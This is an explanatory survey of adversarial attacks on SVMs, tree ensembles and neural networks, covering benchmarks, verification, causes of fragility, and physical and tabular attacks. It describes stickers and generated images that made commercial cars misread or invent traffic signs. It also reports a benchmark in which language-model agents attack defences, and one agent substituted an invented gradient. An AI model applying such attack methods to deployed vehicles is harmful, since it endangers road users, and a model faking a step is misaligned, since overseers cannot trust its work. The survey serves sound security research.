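Durgule wanted to know whether the path of an attack shows how robust a model is. The average loss rose in much the same way for both hardened networks, ending at 0.388 and 0.440, and he concludes that loss curves do not reliably separate strong models from weak ones. But he compared accuracy at ε = 0.2 with loss curves recorded at ε = 0.1, where the two networks have similar robust accuracy and one would expect similar curves.

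His finding on gradient direction is more convincing. Early in the attack, the cosine similarity between successive gradients averaged 0.758 in one hardened network and 0.198 in the other, although both were about equally robust at that budget. A steady gradient is therefore a poor sign of robustness. Durgule did not run AutoAttack, so all the accuracies in the table are upper limits.

*Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) ranked 20 hardened CIFAR-10 models with AutoAttack at a range of L2 budgets, and 17 of them moved by at least five places as the budget changed. Rankings can also depend on the norm, as with one model trained against L∞ changes that ranked first under L∞ but in the bottom half under the other three norms. In the comparison of 2s and 6s, trees came last under every norm, which is more notable given how much rankings can change.

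#### Better combinations of attacks

Scionis and colleagues also built an alternative to AutoAttack by combining attacks that look for the smallest perturbation. They started with no computation assigned and repeatedly gave more to whichever attack improved optimality most per query, counting each forward or backward pass as one query. They chose the combinations using 17 hardened models and tested them on 13 others, with 1,000 images per model. The table compares the largest combination, which can use 12,000 queries per image, with AutoAttack at its standard budgets.

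| Norm | Models on which it matched or beat AutoAttack | Average robust accuracy compared with AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | 10 of 13 | 0.6 points lower |
| L2 | 13 of 13 | 1.5 points lower |
| L∞ | 5 of 13 | 0.2 points higher |

The largest gap was on an ImageNet model under L2, where AutoAttack measured a robust accuracy of 20.3% and the combination measured 15.5%. Under L∞, AutoAttack remains slightly better. AutoAttack's errors therefore seem small for networks made robust by adversarial training.

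The combinations do better when Scionis and colleagues score them on optimality over the whole curve. By this measure they match or beat AutoAttack on 10 to 13 of the 13 models, depending on the norm. But the researchers chose the combinations to maximise this score and built them from the same attacks that define the best known answer, so the comparison at AutoAttack's own budgets is a tougher test.

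Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that their pool contains only gradient-based attacks, so it does not faithfully test defences that mask the gradient. The pool would also be no use against tree ensembles.

They also suggest saving time by rejecting a new defence if a quick test already puts its curve below that of an established one, since a longer test can only lower it further. This is a sensible way to choose what to test further, but it does not prove that the established defence is more robust. A stronger attack might lower that defence's curve too, just as it might lower the SVM's distances in the comparison with trees.

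### Can AI agents find the right attack?

Adapting an attack to an unusual defence takes expert work. AutoAdvExBench tests whether language models can do it. Carlini and colleagues searched about 612,000 papers for defences with public code and got code from 46 of the papers to run, which gave 51 implementations. They added 24 simplified defences from a self-study course.

An agent receives the defence's code, a perturbation budget and 1,000 images, and must return altered versions of the images. It succeeds if the defended model's accuracy falls below half its original value. Carlini and colleagues divided the work into four steps. The table shows how many of the 51 real defences the agent completed each step for when it used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic.

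| Step | Defences |
|---|---|
| Run the defended model on an image | 31 |
| Make it differentiable | 22 |
| Attack it with FGSM | 13 |
| Attack it with PGD | 11 |

Many attempts failed because the agent could not find a useful gradient. In one case it replaced a step that has no derivative with an invented gradient, the sum of the input pixels, which is no help in working out how to fool the model. Older software was another obstacle. No language model broke any of the 16 defences written in the first version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library.

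Results on the simplified defences poorly predicted results on real ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the simplified defences but only 13% of the real ones (a figure caption gives 17%). Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke 54% of the simplified defences and 21% of the real ones.

Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues report newer figures in the conference version of *AutoAdvExBench*. Claude Opus 4 broke 79% of the simplified defences and 30% of the real ones, and a combination of agents broke 87% and 37%. These language models date from 2025, so the figures probably understate what current agents can do.

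It may be impossible for an attack to succeed every time, because some hardened networks keep more than half their accuracy against every attack tried so far. A successful attack also doesn't always settle whether a defence works, since Carlini and colleagues simplified some defences or may have run them with poor settings.

### Proving that no sample exists

Verification bounds the minimum adversarial distance from below, by proving that no perturbation under a given size changes the label.

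#### Neural networks

The two-feature model used earlier to explain PGD has the margin

m = 1.5 − x₁ + x₂ − 3·max(0, 2x₁ + x₂ − 0.1).

The original input is (0, 0), and the label flips when m is negative. An exact method treats the two sides of the kink as separate cases. On the far side, m is 1.8 − 7x₁ − 2x₂. If each feature can change by at most ε, the lowest value there is 1.8 − 9ε, which reaches zero at ε = 0.2. On the near side, m is still positive at ε = 0.2, so the exact L∞ distance is 0.2.

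Interval methods are faster because they let each part of the formula take its worst value separately. The sum −x₁ + x₂ is at least −2ε, and the maximum is at most 3ε − 0.1 once ε is large enough to reach the kink. Together these give m ≥ 1.8 − 11ε, which proves that the label is safe up to ε = 0.164. The bound is too low because it uses x₂ = −ε in one part of the formula and x₂ = +ε in another.

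A linear relaxation preserves the dependence on x₂ by replacing the maximum with a straight line that lies on or above it. At ε = 0.2, the expression inside the maximum runs from −0.7 to 0.5, and the line rises from 0 to 0.5 over that range. This gives m ≥ 0.75 − 3.5x₁ − 0.25x₂, where the right-hand side is never negative within the budget.

| Method | L∞ distance | What it proves |
|---|---|---|
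| Interval bounds | 0.164 | No closer sample exists |
| Linear relaxation | 0.2 | No closer sample exists |
| Exact case split | 0.2 | This is the minimum |
| FGSM | 0.36 | The boundary is no farther away |

The linear relaxation is exact here. In a deep network, the slack from one layer widens the ranges that enter the next, so the final bound is often too loose to be useful. The bound is much tighter if the designers trained the network with verification in mind.

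Exact methods add no approximation error, but the number of cases to check can double with each unit whose input could fall on either side of its kink, so these methods are practical mainly for small networks and small perturbation budgets. Interval bounds take about twice as much computation as classifying the image, so they scale to far larger networks. Many modern verifiers start with a linear relaxation and split cases only where the bound is too loose.

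#### Tree ensembles

The integer program used to attack tree ensembles is also an exact verifier if it finishes. On a hardened version of Kantchelian and colleagues' boosted trees, the solver had not finished after a day. They reported the best sample it found within an hour, so the distances for that model are upper bounds, as they are for the SVM.

*Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) turns the problem into a search for cliques, which are groups of points in a network diagram that are all connected to one another. Each point is a leaf that the input could reach within the budget, and a line connects two leaves from different trees if their boxes overlap. If every pair of boxes in a group overlaps, all of them share at least one input, so a clique with one leaf from each tree is a combination that a real input can reach. If even the clique most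 favourable to the attacker gives the correct label, no adversarial sample exists within the budget.

Checking every clique would be too slow for a large ensemble, so the method divides the trees into small groups, finds the worst clique in each group and adds up the results. The total can therefore include votes that no single input could produce together. Suppose one tree votes for the wrong label only if x₁ is below 0.4, and another only if x₁ is at least 0.5. If the trees are in different groups, the total includes both votes. Merging the groups removes the contradiction but takes longer.

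The user can stop merging at any time and still have a valid lower bound. Chen, Zhang and colleagues report that the method gives tight bounds for boosted ensembles with hundreds of deep trees and runs hundreds of times faster than the integer program.

#### Support vector machines

Ranzato and Zanella, in *Robustness Verification of Support Vector Machines*, use abstract interpretation, which runs the classifier on a whole range of inputs at once. Its simplest form uses intervals, and it works even where the gradient misleads an attacker. In the earlier example with one feature,

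g(x) = exp(−γx²) − exp(−γ(x − 3)²),

plain descent from −0.5 never crossed the boundary when γ was 1, although the boundary is only 2 away. Within a budget ε, the first term is smallest at −0.5 − ε, and the second is largest at −0.5 + ε. The score must stay positive if 0.5 + ε is less than 3.5 − ε, so no adversarial sample exists closer than 1.5. The gap between 1.5 and 2 arises because the calculation uses a different x for each support vector.

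This gap can be much wider with hundreds of support vectors. Ranzato and Zanella narrow it with affine forms, which also record how each intermediate value depends on the input features. They report that the method is fast and can prove robustness for a high share of MNIST test images, with linear, polynomial and RBF kernels. It can still fail to certify a robust image.

Such a verifier could test the SVM's apparent lead in the comparison of 2s and 6s. If its lower bounds for the SVM exceeded the exact distances for the trees, the SVM would be provably harder to fool than the trees on those images.

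## Why do such different models share the weakness?

No single explanation covers every model. In a linear classifier, many small changes to an input can add up to a large change in the output. A decision tree can change its answer when a small change moves an input across a nearby threshold. Different models may also learn the same patterns from the data, including ones that small changes can disrupt. This would explain why adversarial samples transfer between models, but researchers have tested it mainly on neural networks. The table lists the main explanations and the models to which each could apply.

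| Proposed cause | SVMs | Tree ensembles | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many small changes add up | Yes, if linear | In part | In part |
| Thresholds lie close to the input | No | Yes | No |
| The decision boundary tilts towards the data | Yes | Possibly | Yes |
| The model uses patterns people don't notice | Yes, in theory | Possibly | Yes |
| Features overlap inside the model | No | No | Yes |
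| High-dimensional data leave too little room | If the data are spread out | If the data are spread out | If the data are spread out |

### Many small changes add up

According to *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition*, researchers first thought adversarial samples lay in small "pockets" of the input space that random sampling almost never reaches. Gu and Rigazio then found these pockets were fairly large and continuous.

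*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* proposes that networks are fragile because they are too linear. Small changes to the features of a linear model can add up to a larger change in its output when it has more features, as the example with 784 weights showed. Although networks are not linear overall, designers build them from units that are linear over long stretches because these are easier to train.

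The success of FGSM supports this explanation, since FGSM treats the network as linear. Goodfellow and his colleagues changed an image of a digit by increasing amounts in the FGSM direction and found that the class scores changed almost linearly. The wrong label persisted over a wide range of step sizes, which doesn't fit the idea that adversarial samples lie in small pockets.

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" tested whether a maxout network makes the same mistakes as a linear classifier. When both models misclassified a sample crafted against the maxout network, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. By the same measure, an RBF network, which responds only to inputs near certain points, agreed with the maxout network 54.3% of the time. Some of this agreement may reflect which digits look alike, such as 4 and 9.

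The paper calls RBF networks "naturally immune" because they have little confidence in their mistakes. At ε = 0.25, the RBF network's average confidence was 1.2% on its mistakes and 60.6% on unaltered digits. But it still misclassified 55.4% of the altered digits, so the low confidence helps only if the system rejects uncertain answers.

Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, tested the linearity assumption. Many networks are piecewise linear, so a straight path from an image to its FGSM version divides into segments on which the network is exactly linear. They found that the path crossed many segments, whereas it would be a single segment if the linearity explanation held in its strictest form. In one comparison, the FGSM direction had a median of 1.36 times as many segments per unit of length as a random direction. Networks hardened against attack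 had up to five times fewer segments than ordinary ones, so the more robust networks were also more linear.

Along the path, the gradient also differed from its starting value by more than 250% on average. Sotoudeh and Thakur conclude that the linear explanation is false. This seems too strong, because a gradient that kept its direction but became 3.5 times as long would also differ by 250%, and the attack would then work better than predicted. FGSM needs only a direction in which the loss keeps rising. Their results do show that excessive linearity does not distinguish fragile networks from robust ones.

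### Thresholds close to the input

Kantchelian and colleagues offer boosted trees as a counterexample to the linear explanation. These models are extremely nonlinear, but they were even easier to fool than the neural network in the researchers' comparison.

Thresholds can explain why decision trees share the weakness. In a linear model, a tiny change to a feature has a tiny effect, but in a tree, it can have the same effect as a much larger change if it crosses a threshold.

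Suppose an ensemble has one single-split tree for each of 784 pixels. Each threshold is 0.01 away from the pixel's current value, and crossing it changes the score by 0.005. Crossing all of them changes the score by 3.92. The linear model with 784 weights needed ten times as much change per pixel, 0.1, for the same effect.

Boosted trees show that a model doesn't have to be linear to be vulnerable to adversarial samples. However, the ensemble sums the outputs of its trees, so small effects still add up, and this accumulation could still be part of the cause.

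A tree's thresholds can end up close to inputs because splits are selected by how well they separate the classes, regardless of how close the threshold is to the data. SVMs, by contrast, are trained to have a wide margin. Programs that train trees commonly place each threshold halfway between two neighbouring values in the training set. With 256 brightness levels scaled from 0 to 1, the halfway point between black and the next level is 1/510, or about 0.002. This probably explains the 0.002 threshold that Demontis and colleagues found in a random forest.

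More training data can make the problem worse by filling the gaps between observed values. But a feature with widely separated values can have thresholds far from any input, which may be why Zaro's traffic detectors resisted attack. This explanation is inferred from how trees work. Kantchelian and colleagues measured how fragile their ensembles were but didn't test whether moving the thresholds away from the data would make the ensembles more robust.

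### Boundaries tilted towards the data

Tanay and Griffin raised two objections to the linear explanation in *A boundary tilting perspective on the phenomenon of adversarial examples* (2016), according to *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition*. First, adding features increases the score of the original input as well as the effect of the perturbation. If every pixel becomes a block of four, both become four times as large, so the attack is no easier. Second, some linear models are not fragile.

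"A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples" argues that a boundary can classify the data correctly even when it is tilted relative to them. Suppose one class lies at (x₁, x₂) = (−1, 0) and the other at (1, 0), so x₂ never varies in real inputs. The boundary x₁ = 0 is at a distance of 1 from both points. The boundary x₁ + 10x₂ = 0 also separates them perfectly but lies only 1/√101, or about 0.1, from each. An attacker can cross it with a small change, mainly to x₂.

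This explains how two equally accurate models can differ greatly in robustness. It applies to any model whose boundary can tilt, including an SVM. However, an SVM trained on these two points would learn the first boundary because it has the wider margin. Training is more likely to tilt the boundary when the second feature carries useful information.

### Patterns that people don't notice

Suppose two classes have average feature values of (1, 0.1) and (−1, −0.1). Within each class, the first feature has a standard deviation of 1 and the second has a standard deviation of 0.05. If the features follow independent bell curves, the most accurate classifier is linear, with weights of 1 and 40. The table compares this classifier with ones that use only one of the features.

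| Features used | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, each feature changed by up to 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 98.7% | 7.6% |
| First only | 84.1% | 78.8% |
| Second only | 97.7% | 2.3% |

The second feature predicts the class well, but a small change to the input reverses which class it indicates. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, call this a non-robust feature. They define a feature as any function that turns an input into a number. It is useful if that number correlates with the correct label, and non-robust if an attacker can remove or reverse the correlation with a change of the allowed size. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it does not penalize a model for using such features.

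They tested whether images contain useful features of this kind:

1. Take a training image and choose a wrong label for it.
2. Add a small perturbation that makes an ordinary network give that label.
3. Store the altered image with the wrong label. To a person, it looks like an ordinary image that someone has mislabelled.
4. Repeat for the whole training set, and train a new network on the result.
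5. Test the new network on unaltered images with correct labels.

One version assigned the wrong labels at random. The other gave every image in a class the same wrong label, so all the dogs might be labeled frogs. A network that learned the visible shapes in this second version would call a real dog a frog.

| Training data | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
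| Altered images, random wrong labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, fixed wrong labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10, so the perturbations must contain patterns that help classify real images. To test whether these patterns also explain transfer, Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the set with fixed wrong labels. Adversarial samples from the original network most often fooled the designs that learned most from this set.

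Goh showed that the experiment's perturbations can also add a little robust information, which accounts for a small part of the accuracy with random labels. Fixed labels avoid this problem because the visible content then points to the wrong answer. Nakkiran constructed adversarial samples that don't transfer and don't teach a new network to classify real images. Ilyas and colleagues therefore accept that non-robust features may not be the only cause.

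In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated both experiments on CIFAR-10. Ordinary perturbations gave accuracies of 62.0% with random labels and 33.4% with fixed labels. Perturbations designed not to transfer gave 11.3% and 7.8%, about the same as guessing. Crawford and colleagues call the second kind of sample "adversarial bugs", meaning blind spots specific to one trained network.

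To find out how often adversarial samples exploit quirks of a single network, researchers trained four more copies of the attacked network from different random starting points. They measured how much each perturbation changed the copies' average output, on a scale where 1 is the typical difference between real images of the two classes. With an L∞ budget of 3/255, 39.6% of successful samples scored below 0.1, compared with only 0.2% at 8/255. Very small perturbations therefore often exploit quirks of one network, while larger ones mostly exploit something its copies share.

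The copies all have the same design, so a shared weakness could come from the design as well as the data. The training experiments are better evidence that the patterns predict labels.

#### Do robust features make a robust model?

Ilyas and colleagues also created images meant to contain only robust features. For each original training image, they adjusted an unrelated image until it produced the same activations in a hardened network's last hidden layer. Ordinary training on the adjusted images produced a partly robust network. In Crawford and colleagues' replication, this network kept 42.2% accuracy at 3/255, compared with 3.7% for a network trained on the original images. At 8/255 it kept only 2.0%, while the hardened network kept 61.6%.

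*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether non-robust features are useful in general. According to Crawford and colleagues, it also takes the gap at 8/255 as a sign that robust features alone are not enough for robustness. They disagree, because most successful attacks at that budget also changed the outputs of the network's copies. They conclude that the images still contained non-robust features and that the new network had learned them again.

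*Reducing Information Dependency Does Not Cause Training Data Privacy* (Torp, Smith and Breuer, 2026) provides a less direct test. An attacker with access to a face-recognition network can sometimes reconstruct recognisable faces from its training data. If non-robust features identify people but are meaningless to human viewers, a network that relies on them should reveal less. Torp and colleagues trained a network to favour such features, and the share of reconstructions that a separate network could identify fell from 84% to 6.5%. This fits the theory, but the reconstruction attacks also follow gradients, so they may have failed partly because the gradients became less useful.

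All these experiments used neural networks, but the definition of a non-robust feature applies to any classifier, and the two-feature example could also describe a linear SVM. Tree ensembles could learn such features too, but it would take a similar training experiment to show how much of their fragility comes from those features.

### Features that overlap inside a network

A network can represent more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction in the space of neuron activity and letting the directions overlap slightly. Researchers call this superposition. It works well if few features are active at once, because the interference between them stays small.

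An attacker can activate many overlapping features together. If 50 features each overlap with a target feature by 0.1, activating each by 0.1 raises the target's activity by 50 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.5. Small effects add up as they do in the linear explanation, but inside the network. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) points out that an attacker can combine features in ways that never occur in natural data. It also notes that some networks pack their features tightly, such as ResNet-18, which computes 1,000 class scores from 512 numbers.

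Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this on small networks that compress 100 features into 20 neurons and then reconstruct them. They controlled the amount of superposition by changing how often each feature was active. Networks with more superposition were generally more fragile, and adversarial training reduced superposition. But some adversarially trained networks were more robust than their level of superposition predicted, so how the features overlap probably matters as well as how much.

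Gorton and Lewis could not control superposition in a full-sized network. Instead, they trained sparse autoencoders, which are meant to break a network's activity down into separate features, on ResNet-18 and found that these worked better on hardened versions of the network. They take this as a sign of less superposition, but the activity of hardened networks might be simpler, and so easier to reconstruct, for other reasons.

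Gorton and Lewis suggest that superposition, the overlap of learned features in a hidden layer, may be the primary cause of adversarial samples in neural networks. It can't explain why linear classifiers and decision trees are also vulnerable to them, because these models have no hidden layers.

### Are adversarial samples unavoidable?

Some mathematical arguments apply to every classifier, including SVMs and trees. Suppose the inputs have any number of independent features, each following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and a classifier misclassifies one input in 1,000. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, at least half of all inputs then lie within an L2 distance of 3.09 of a misclassified one.

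This distance, 3.09, doesn't depend on the number of features, *n*, but the typical length of an input is √*n*. The distance is about 11% of an input's length with 784 features and 0.8% with 150,000. Even a very accurate classifier would therefore have errors close to most inputs.

*Adversarial Spheres* (Gilmer et al., 2018) makes a similar argument for points spread evenly over a sphere. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (Shafahi et al., 2019) considers classes spread through the cube of all possible images. Its result assumes a limit on how densely the images of a class can cluster, and weakens as that limit rises.

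Real images don't fit the simple versions of these assumptions. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar values, while random pixels look like static, so photographs occupy a tiny part of the cube. If they cluster tightly enough, the bound of Shafahi and colleagues is too weak to rule out a robust classifier. The number of pixels is also a poor guide to vulnerability, since enlarging every image adds pixels without making the classes harder to separate.

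People correctly label many images that fool a network, so small perturbations of these images don't have to fool every classifier. The arguments also assume that the classifier makes some errors. In the sphere problem, a classifier that measures each point's distance from the centre makes none, so it has no adversarial samples on the spheres.

*Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) points out that, even where their assumptions hold, these arguments don't explain why an attacker can find adversarial samples so easily. It proves that a small step along the gradient can reverse the output of a fully connected network with random weights. Such a network has learned nothing from data, so its sensitivity can't come from non-robust features. But its labels are meaningless, so the proof doesn't show that a network trained to be accurate must be equally fragile.

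## Do the attacks survive the limits of real objects and real data?

Printed patterns can fool a classifier through a camera, but their success depends on distance, angle and what the rest of the system does with the classifier's output. When the input is a table or a file, the attacker has to obey rules about which values can occur together, but these rules rarely make a model safe on their own.

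### Why a printed perturbation can disappear

The attacks described so far assume that the model receives exactly the numbers the attacker chose. If the picture is printed and photographed, the ink, lighting, lens and sensor change those numbers. Colours shift, fine detail blurs, and the print rarely lines up with the camera's pixels.

The linear model with 784 weights shows why alignment matters. The perturbation that matched every weight's sign moved the score by 3.92. If the photograph shifts this pattern sideways by one pixel and neighbouring weights have unrelated signs, each change is multiplied by the wrong weight, and the typical effect drops to 0.14, the same as for random noise. This drop should be smaller in a network whose gradient varies smoothly across the image.

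In *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016), Kurakin and colleagues printed adversarial images, photographed them with a phone and gave the photographs to Inception v3. The network still misclassified a significant fraction of them. According to *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), FGSM samples survived especially well. The iterative attack probably fits its perturbation more closely to the exact pixels, including details that the camera loses. Wiyatno and colleagues caution that the prints seem to work only when they are directly in front of the camera and the lighting, distance and angle vary little.

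*Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) repeated the test with six images and identified printing distortion as the main obstacle. Its attack computes the loss from the model's predictions on physical images, but computes the gradient as if printing and photography did not change the image. In many cases, this reduced accuracy on the photographs to zero with changes of at most 16 brightness levels out of 255. The same samples worked poorly as image files because the attack had fitted them to the printer and camera.

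### Optimising over many views

An attacker who doesn't know the camera's exact position can look for a perturbation that works from many positions. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) calls this method expectation over transformation (EOT). It maximises

the average of L(t(*x* + δ), *y*) over random transformations t,

where each t might rotate, shrink or darken the image. In its basic form, the attack runs as follows:

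1. Choose the range of angles, distances and lighting conditions to cover.
2. Draw several transformations at random and apply each to the altered image.
3. Compute the gradient of each loss with respect to the untransformed image, and average the gradients.
4. Take a step, project the result back into the budget, and repeat with new transformations.

Suppose the gradient of the loss is (3, 4) from one viewpoint and (3, −4) from another. A step of length 1 along the first gradient raises the first loss by 5 but lowers the second by 1.4. The average gradient is (3, 0), and a step of length 1 along it raises both losses by 3. The attacker accepts a smaller increase from the first viewpoint to get an increase from both. This is one reason physical attacks usually need much larger perturbations than digital ones, as *The Outline of Deception* (2025) points out.

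For a solid object, the transformation includes rendering a 3D model from a random viewpoint. The EOT paper used this to make the first 3D-printed adversarial objects. The best known is a turtle, which a classifier labelled a rifle from most angles, according to Wiyatno and colleagues.

### Patches and altered road signs

In a patch attack, the attacker changes one small region as much as necessary, without trying to keep the change faint, then prints it and places it on or near an object. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) credits Brown and colleagues with introducing the idea, which dates from 2017. A patch can also be universal, meaning that the attacker designs it once and uses it in many scenes.

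In 2018 Eykholt and colleagues put black-and-white stickers on traffic signs. Their method, robust physical perturbations (RP2), optimises the stickers over a range of physical conditions. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* reports that the altered signs fooled classifiers at a high rate in drive-by tests. Other researchers had claimed that a moving car would be safe from such attacks because its view of a sign keeps changing.

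*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claimed the first successful physical attack on a commercial classification system. Its altered signs consistently fooled a car's sign-recognition system in real driving.

### Tests on commercial cars

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested whether such results carry over to other cars. They tried to stop four popular 2023 and 2024 car models from recognising STOP signs and 25 mph speed limit signs. They used RP2 and two later methods, SIB and FTE, to craft stickers against two publicly available detectors, which have to find a sign in the scene as well as identify it.

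Not every car recognised both signs, which left five pairs of car and sign. The researchers tested 30 combinations of pair, attack and surrogate model, driving past each altered sign three times at 5 mph. Two combinations succeeded every time, and both used a STOP sign against the same car. The other 28 always failed. The success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% for transfer attacks in the original papers. FTE failed on every car, although its inventors had reported success on a commercial vehicle.

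None of the original teams had published their code, so Wang and colleagues had to rebuild the attacks. In the original test conditions, the rebuilt attacks did about as well as the originals or better, so faulty copies are an unlikely explanation.

#### Cars that remember signs

Wang and colleagues think one cause may be that the cars remember signs. They showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still treated the sign as present.

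To hide a sign from such a car, the attack has to work at every moment when the car could detect and store it. An attack that makes a nonexistent sign appear has to work only once. If an attack succeeds with probability p at each of m separate moments, then

hiding succeeds with probability pᵐ, and appearing with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵐ.

With p = 0.5 and m = 5, the results are 3.1% and 96.9%. The table shows how this adjustment affects hiding attacks that Wang and colleagues tested outdoors on academic models at distances up to 30 metres.

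| Hiding attack on a STOP sign | Average success across distances | Adjusted for memory |
|---|---|---|
| RP2, white-box | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| SIB, white-box | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| FTE, white-box | 47.5% | 5.2% |
| Average of all three, transferred | 39.1% | 12.6% |

With the same adjustment, SIB's appearing attack reached 87.6% in the white-box test and 64.2% when transferred.

Memory can't fully explain the failures on real cars. The one car that didn't remember signs resisted all six attacks tried on it, while the car that two attacks fooled did remember signs. Poor transfer from the surrogates probably also played a part. The formula multiplies the probabilities as if each moment were independent. A sticker that fools a model at one moment may be more likely to fool it at the next, which would make hiding a sign easier than the formula predicts.

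#### Making a sign appear

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, tested the easier kind of attack, using an image generator to design pictures that resemble logos or graffiti but that a detector identifies as traffic signs. They tried the pictures on two commercial cars, making ten drives in each scenario with the picture either in front of the car or to one side. The attack succeeded 97% of the time, causing one car to display a 5 km/h speed limit and the other a "Children Crossing" sign.

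An ordinary fake sign could also fool a car, so the attack adds something only if people don't recognise the picture as a sign. In a survey of 121 people, 21% thought the pictures showed a real sign, compared with 90% for genuine signs, but only 41% thought the pictures were likely to appear in daily life. The commercial tests measured only what the cars displayed. The evidence that such a picture can make a car brake comes from ten simulated drives, in which the car stopped every time.

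### How far away and from what angle?

Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *AdvScene*, attached printed patches to seven objects, including road signs, a laptop and a book, and took about 305 photographs of each scene. They knew the classifier and tried to make it output one chosen wrong label. They also tried the common shortcut of adjusting the patch's shape for each viewpoint and pasting it into a clean image of the scene. The table shows some of the success rates.

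| Distance | Viewing angle | Printed patch | Pasted patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | Under 15° | 62.6% | 50.0% |
| Under 1 m | 15° to 45° | 30.2% | 57.7% |
| Under 1 m | 45° or more | 0.2% | 59.9% |
| 1 to 3 m | 45° or more | 66.9% | 55.6% |
| 3 m or more | Under 15° | 24.7% | 13.9% |
| All photographs | All angles | 45.3% | 51.7% |

Overall, the shortcut overestimates the patch's success rate by only about six percentage points. But for close, steep views it predicts that the patch will usually work, when it almost never does. The effect of a steep angle also depends on distance, since steep views from 1 to 3 metres had the highest success rate of all.

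Distance also weakened attacks on detectors in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025), which tested 30 types of printed patch. The detector's average precision, a combined measure of missed objects and false alarms, rose from 60% to 85% as the distance increased to nine metres. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) claims that patches made using two detectors at once also fool detectors not used to make them, and keep working in real scenes. The tests on commercial cars show why fooling a detector doesn't prove that a complete car is vulnerable.

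### Rules for tables and files

Any mixture of pixel values is a valid picture, but tables and files have stricter rules. A loan applicant can't change their age, and someone adding content to a file may only be able to increase its counts. Other features depend on each other. If a table lists a web address's length and its number of digits, the number of digits can't exceed the length.

Limits on which features an attacker can change may force larger changes or make an attack impossible. Suppose a linear SVM gives a file a score of 12, with weights of 3 and −1 on two counts. The smallest change in L1 distance that brings the score to 0 is to lower the first count by 4. If counts can only rise, the attacker has to raise the second by 12 instead. If both weights were positive, no permitted change would lower the score.

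Even a valid-looking list of features may match no working file. In 2020 Pierazzi and colleagues described this as the gap between feature space, where the attacker calculates, and problem space, where the real objects exist. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* gives the example of replacing a program's instruction to write a file with one to read a file, which might make the program do something else or crash. The change is also not "small" in any obvious sense, so gradient attacks are harder to apply.

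### The PDF malware experiment

Biggio and colleagues tested their gradient attack on detectors of malicious PDF files. They repeatedly split 500 malicious and 500 legitimate files into equal training and test sets, and chose each detector's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 0.5% of legitimate files. The features were counts of about 100 keywords that describe a PDF's structure. The attacker could only add keywords, up to 50 per file.

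In the full-knowledge test, the attacker knew the trained model. In the limited-knowledge test, the attacker knew the features and model type, and trained a surrogate on 100 other files labelled by the target model.

An attacker with full knowledge could nearly always evade the linear SVM by adding 5 to 10 keywords, whatever the value of the training penalty C. The SVM with an RBF kernel was harder to evade, and the neural networks seemed much more robust. An attacker with limited knowledge was only slightly less successful.

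The neural networks' apparent robustness was mostly gradient masking. Their scores were so flat far from the decision boundary that the attack often couldn't get started. When Biggio and colleagues added the density term, which pulls a sample towards legitimate files, the attack succeeded much more often against the networks and the RBF SVM, but less often against the linear SVM, whose gradient had already guided the attack well.

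These results concern keyword counts. Biggio and colleagues argue that an attacker can easily produce a file with the desired counts, but that features such as short sequences of bytes are harder to control. They suggest altering the real object at each step, so that the attack never moves far from an object that can exist.

### Tabular models under constraints

TabularBench, a benchmark for attacks on tabular data, enforces such rules. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues, 2025) uses three of its datasets, which cover credit applications (28 features, 9 rules), phishing web addresses (63 features, 14 rules) and patients in intensive care (186 features, 31 rules).

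They compared tree ensembles and neural networks with two tabular foundation models, TabPFNv2 and TabICL, which are transformers trained in advance on many tables. To classify a new row, the models take labelled rows as part of their input and need no further training.

The attack first follows the gradient, penalizing broken rules and repairing invalid values. It then runs a genetic search, which keeps and recombines the most promising samples. Only the search applies to tree ensembles. The table shows accuracy on the positive class (phishing addresses, for example) before and after the attack. STG is a neural network that learns to ignore some features.

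| Model | Credit | Phishing | Intensive care |
|---|---|---|---|
| STG | 66.0% → 52.6% | 93.3% → 56.9% | 77.6% → 63.6% |
| Random forest | 64.6% → 27.5% | 95.9% → 48.3% | 49.3% → 11.0% |
| XGBoost | 67.9% → 10.3% | 97.4% → 16.3% | 80.4% → 35.7% |
| TabPFNv2 | 59.7% → 9.0% | 97.1% → 25.2% | 70.7% → 30.8% |
| TabICL | 59.6% → 10.2% | 96.7% → 20.2% | 75.5% → 30.5% |

The rules don't make these models safe. The foundation models are about as fragile as XGBoost, while STG is the most robust on all three datasets.

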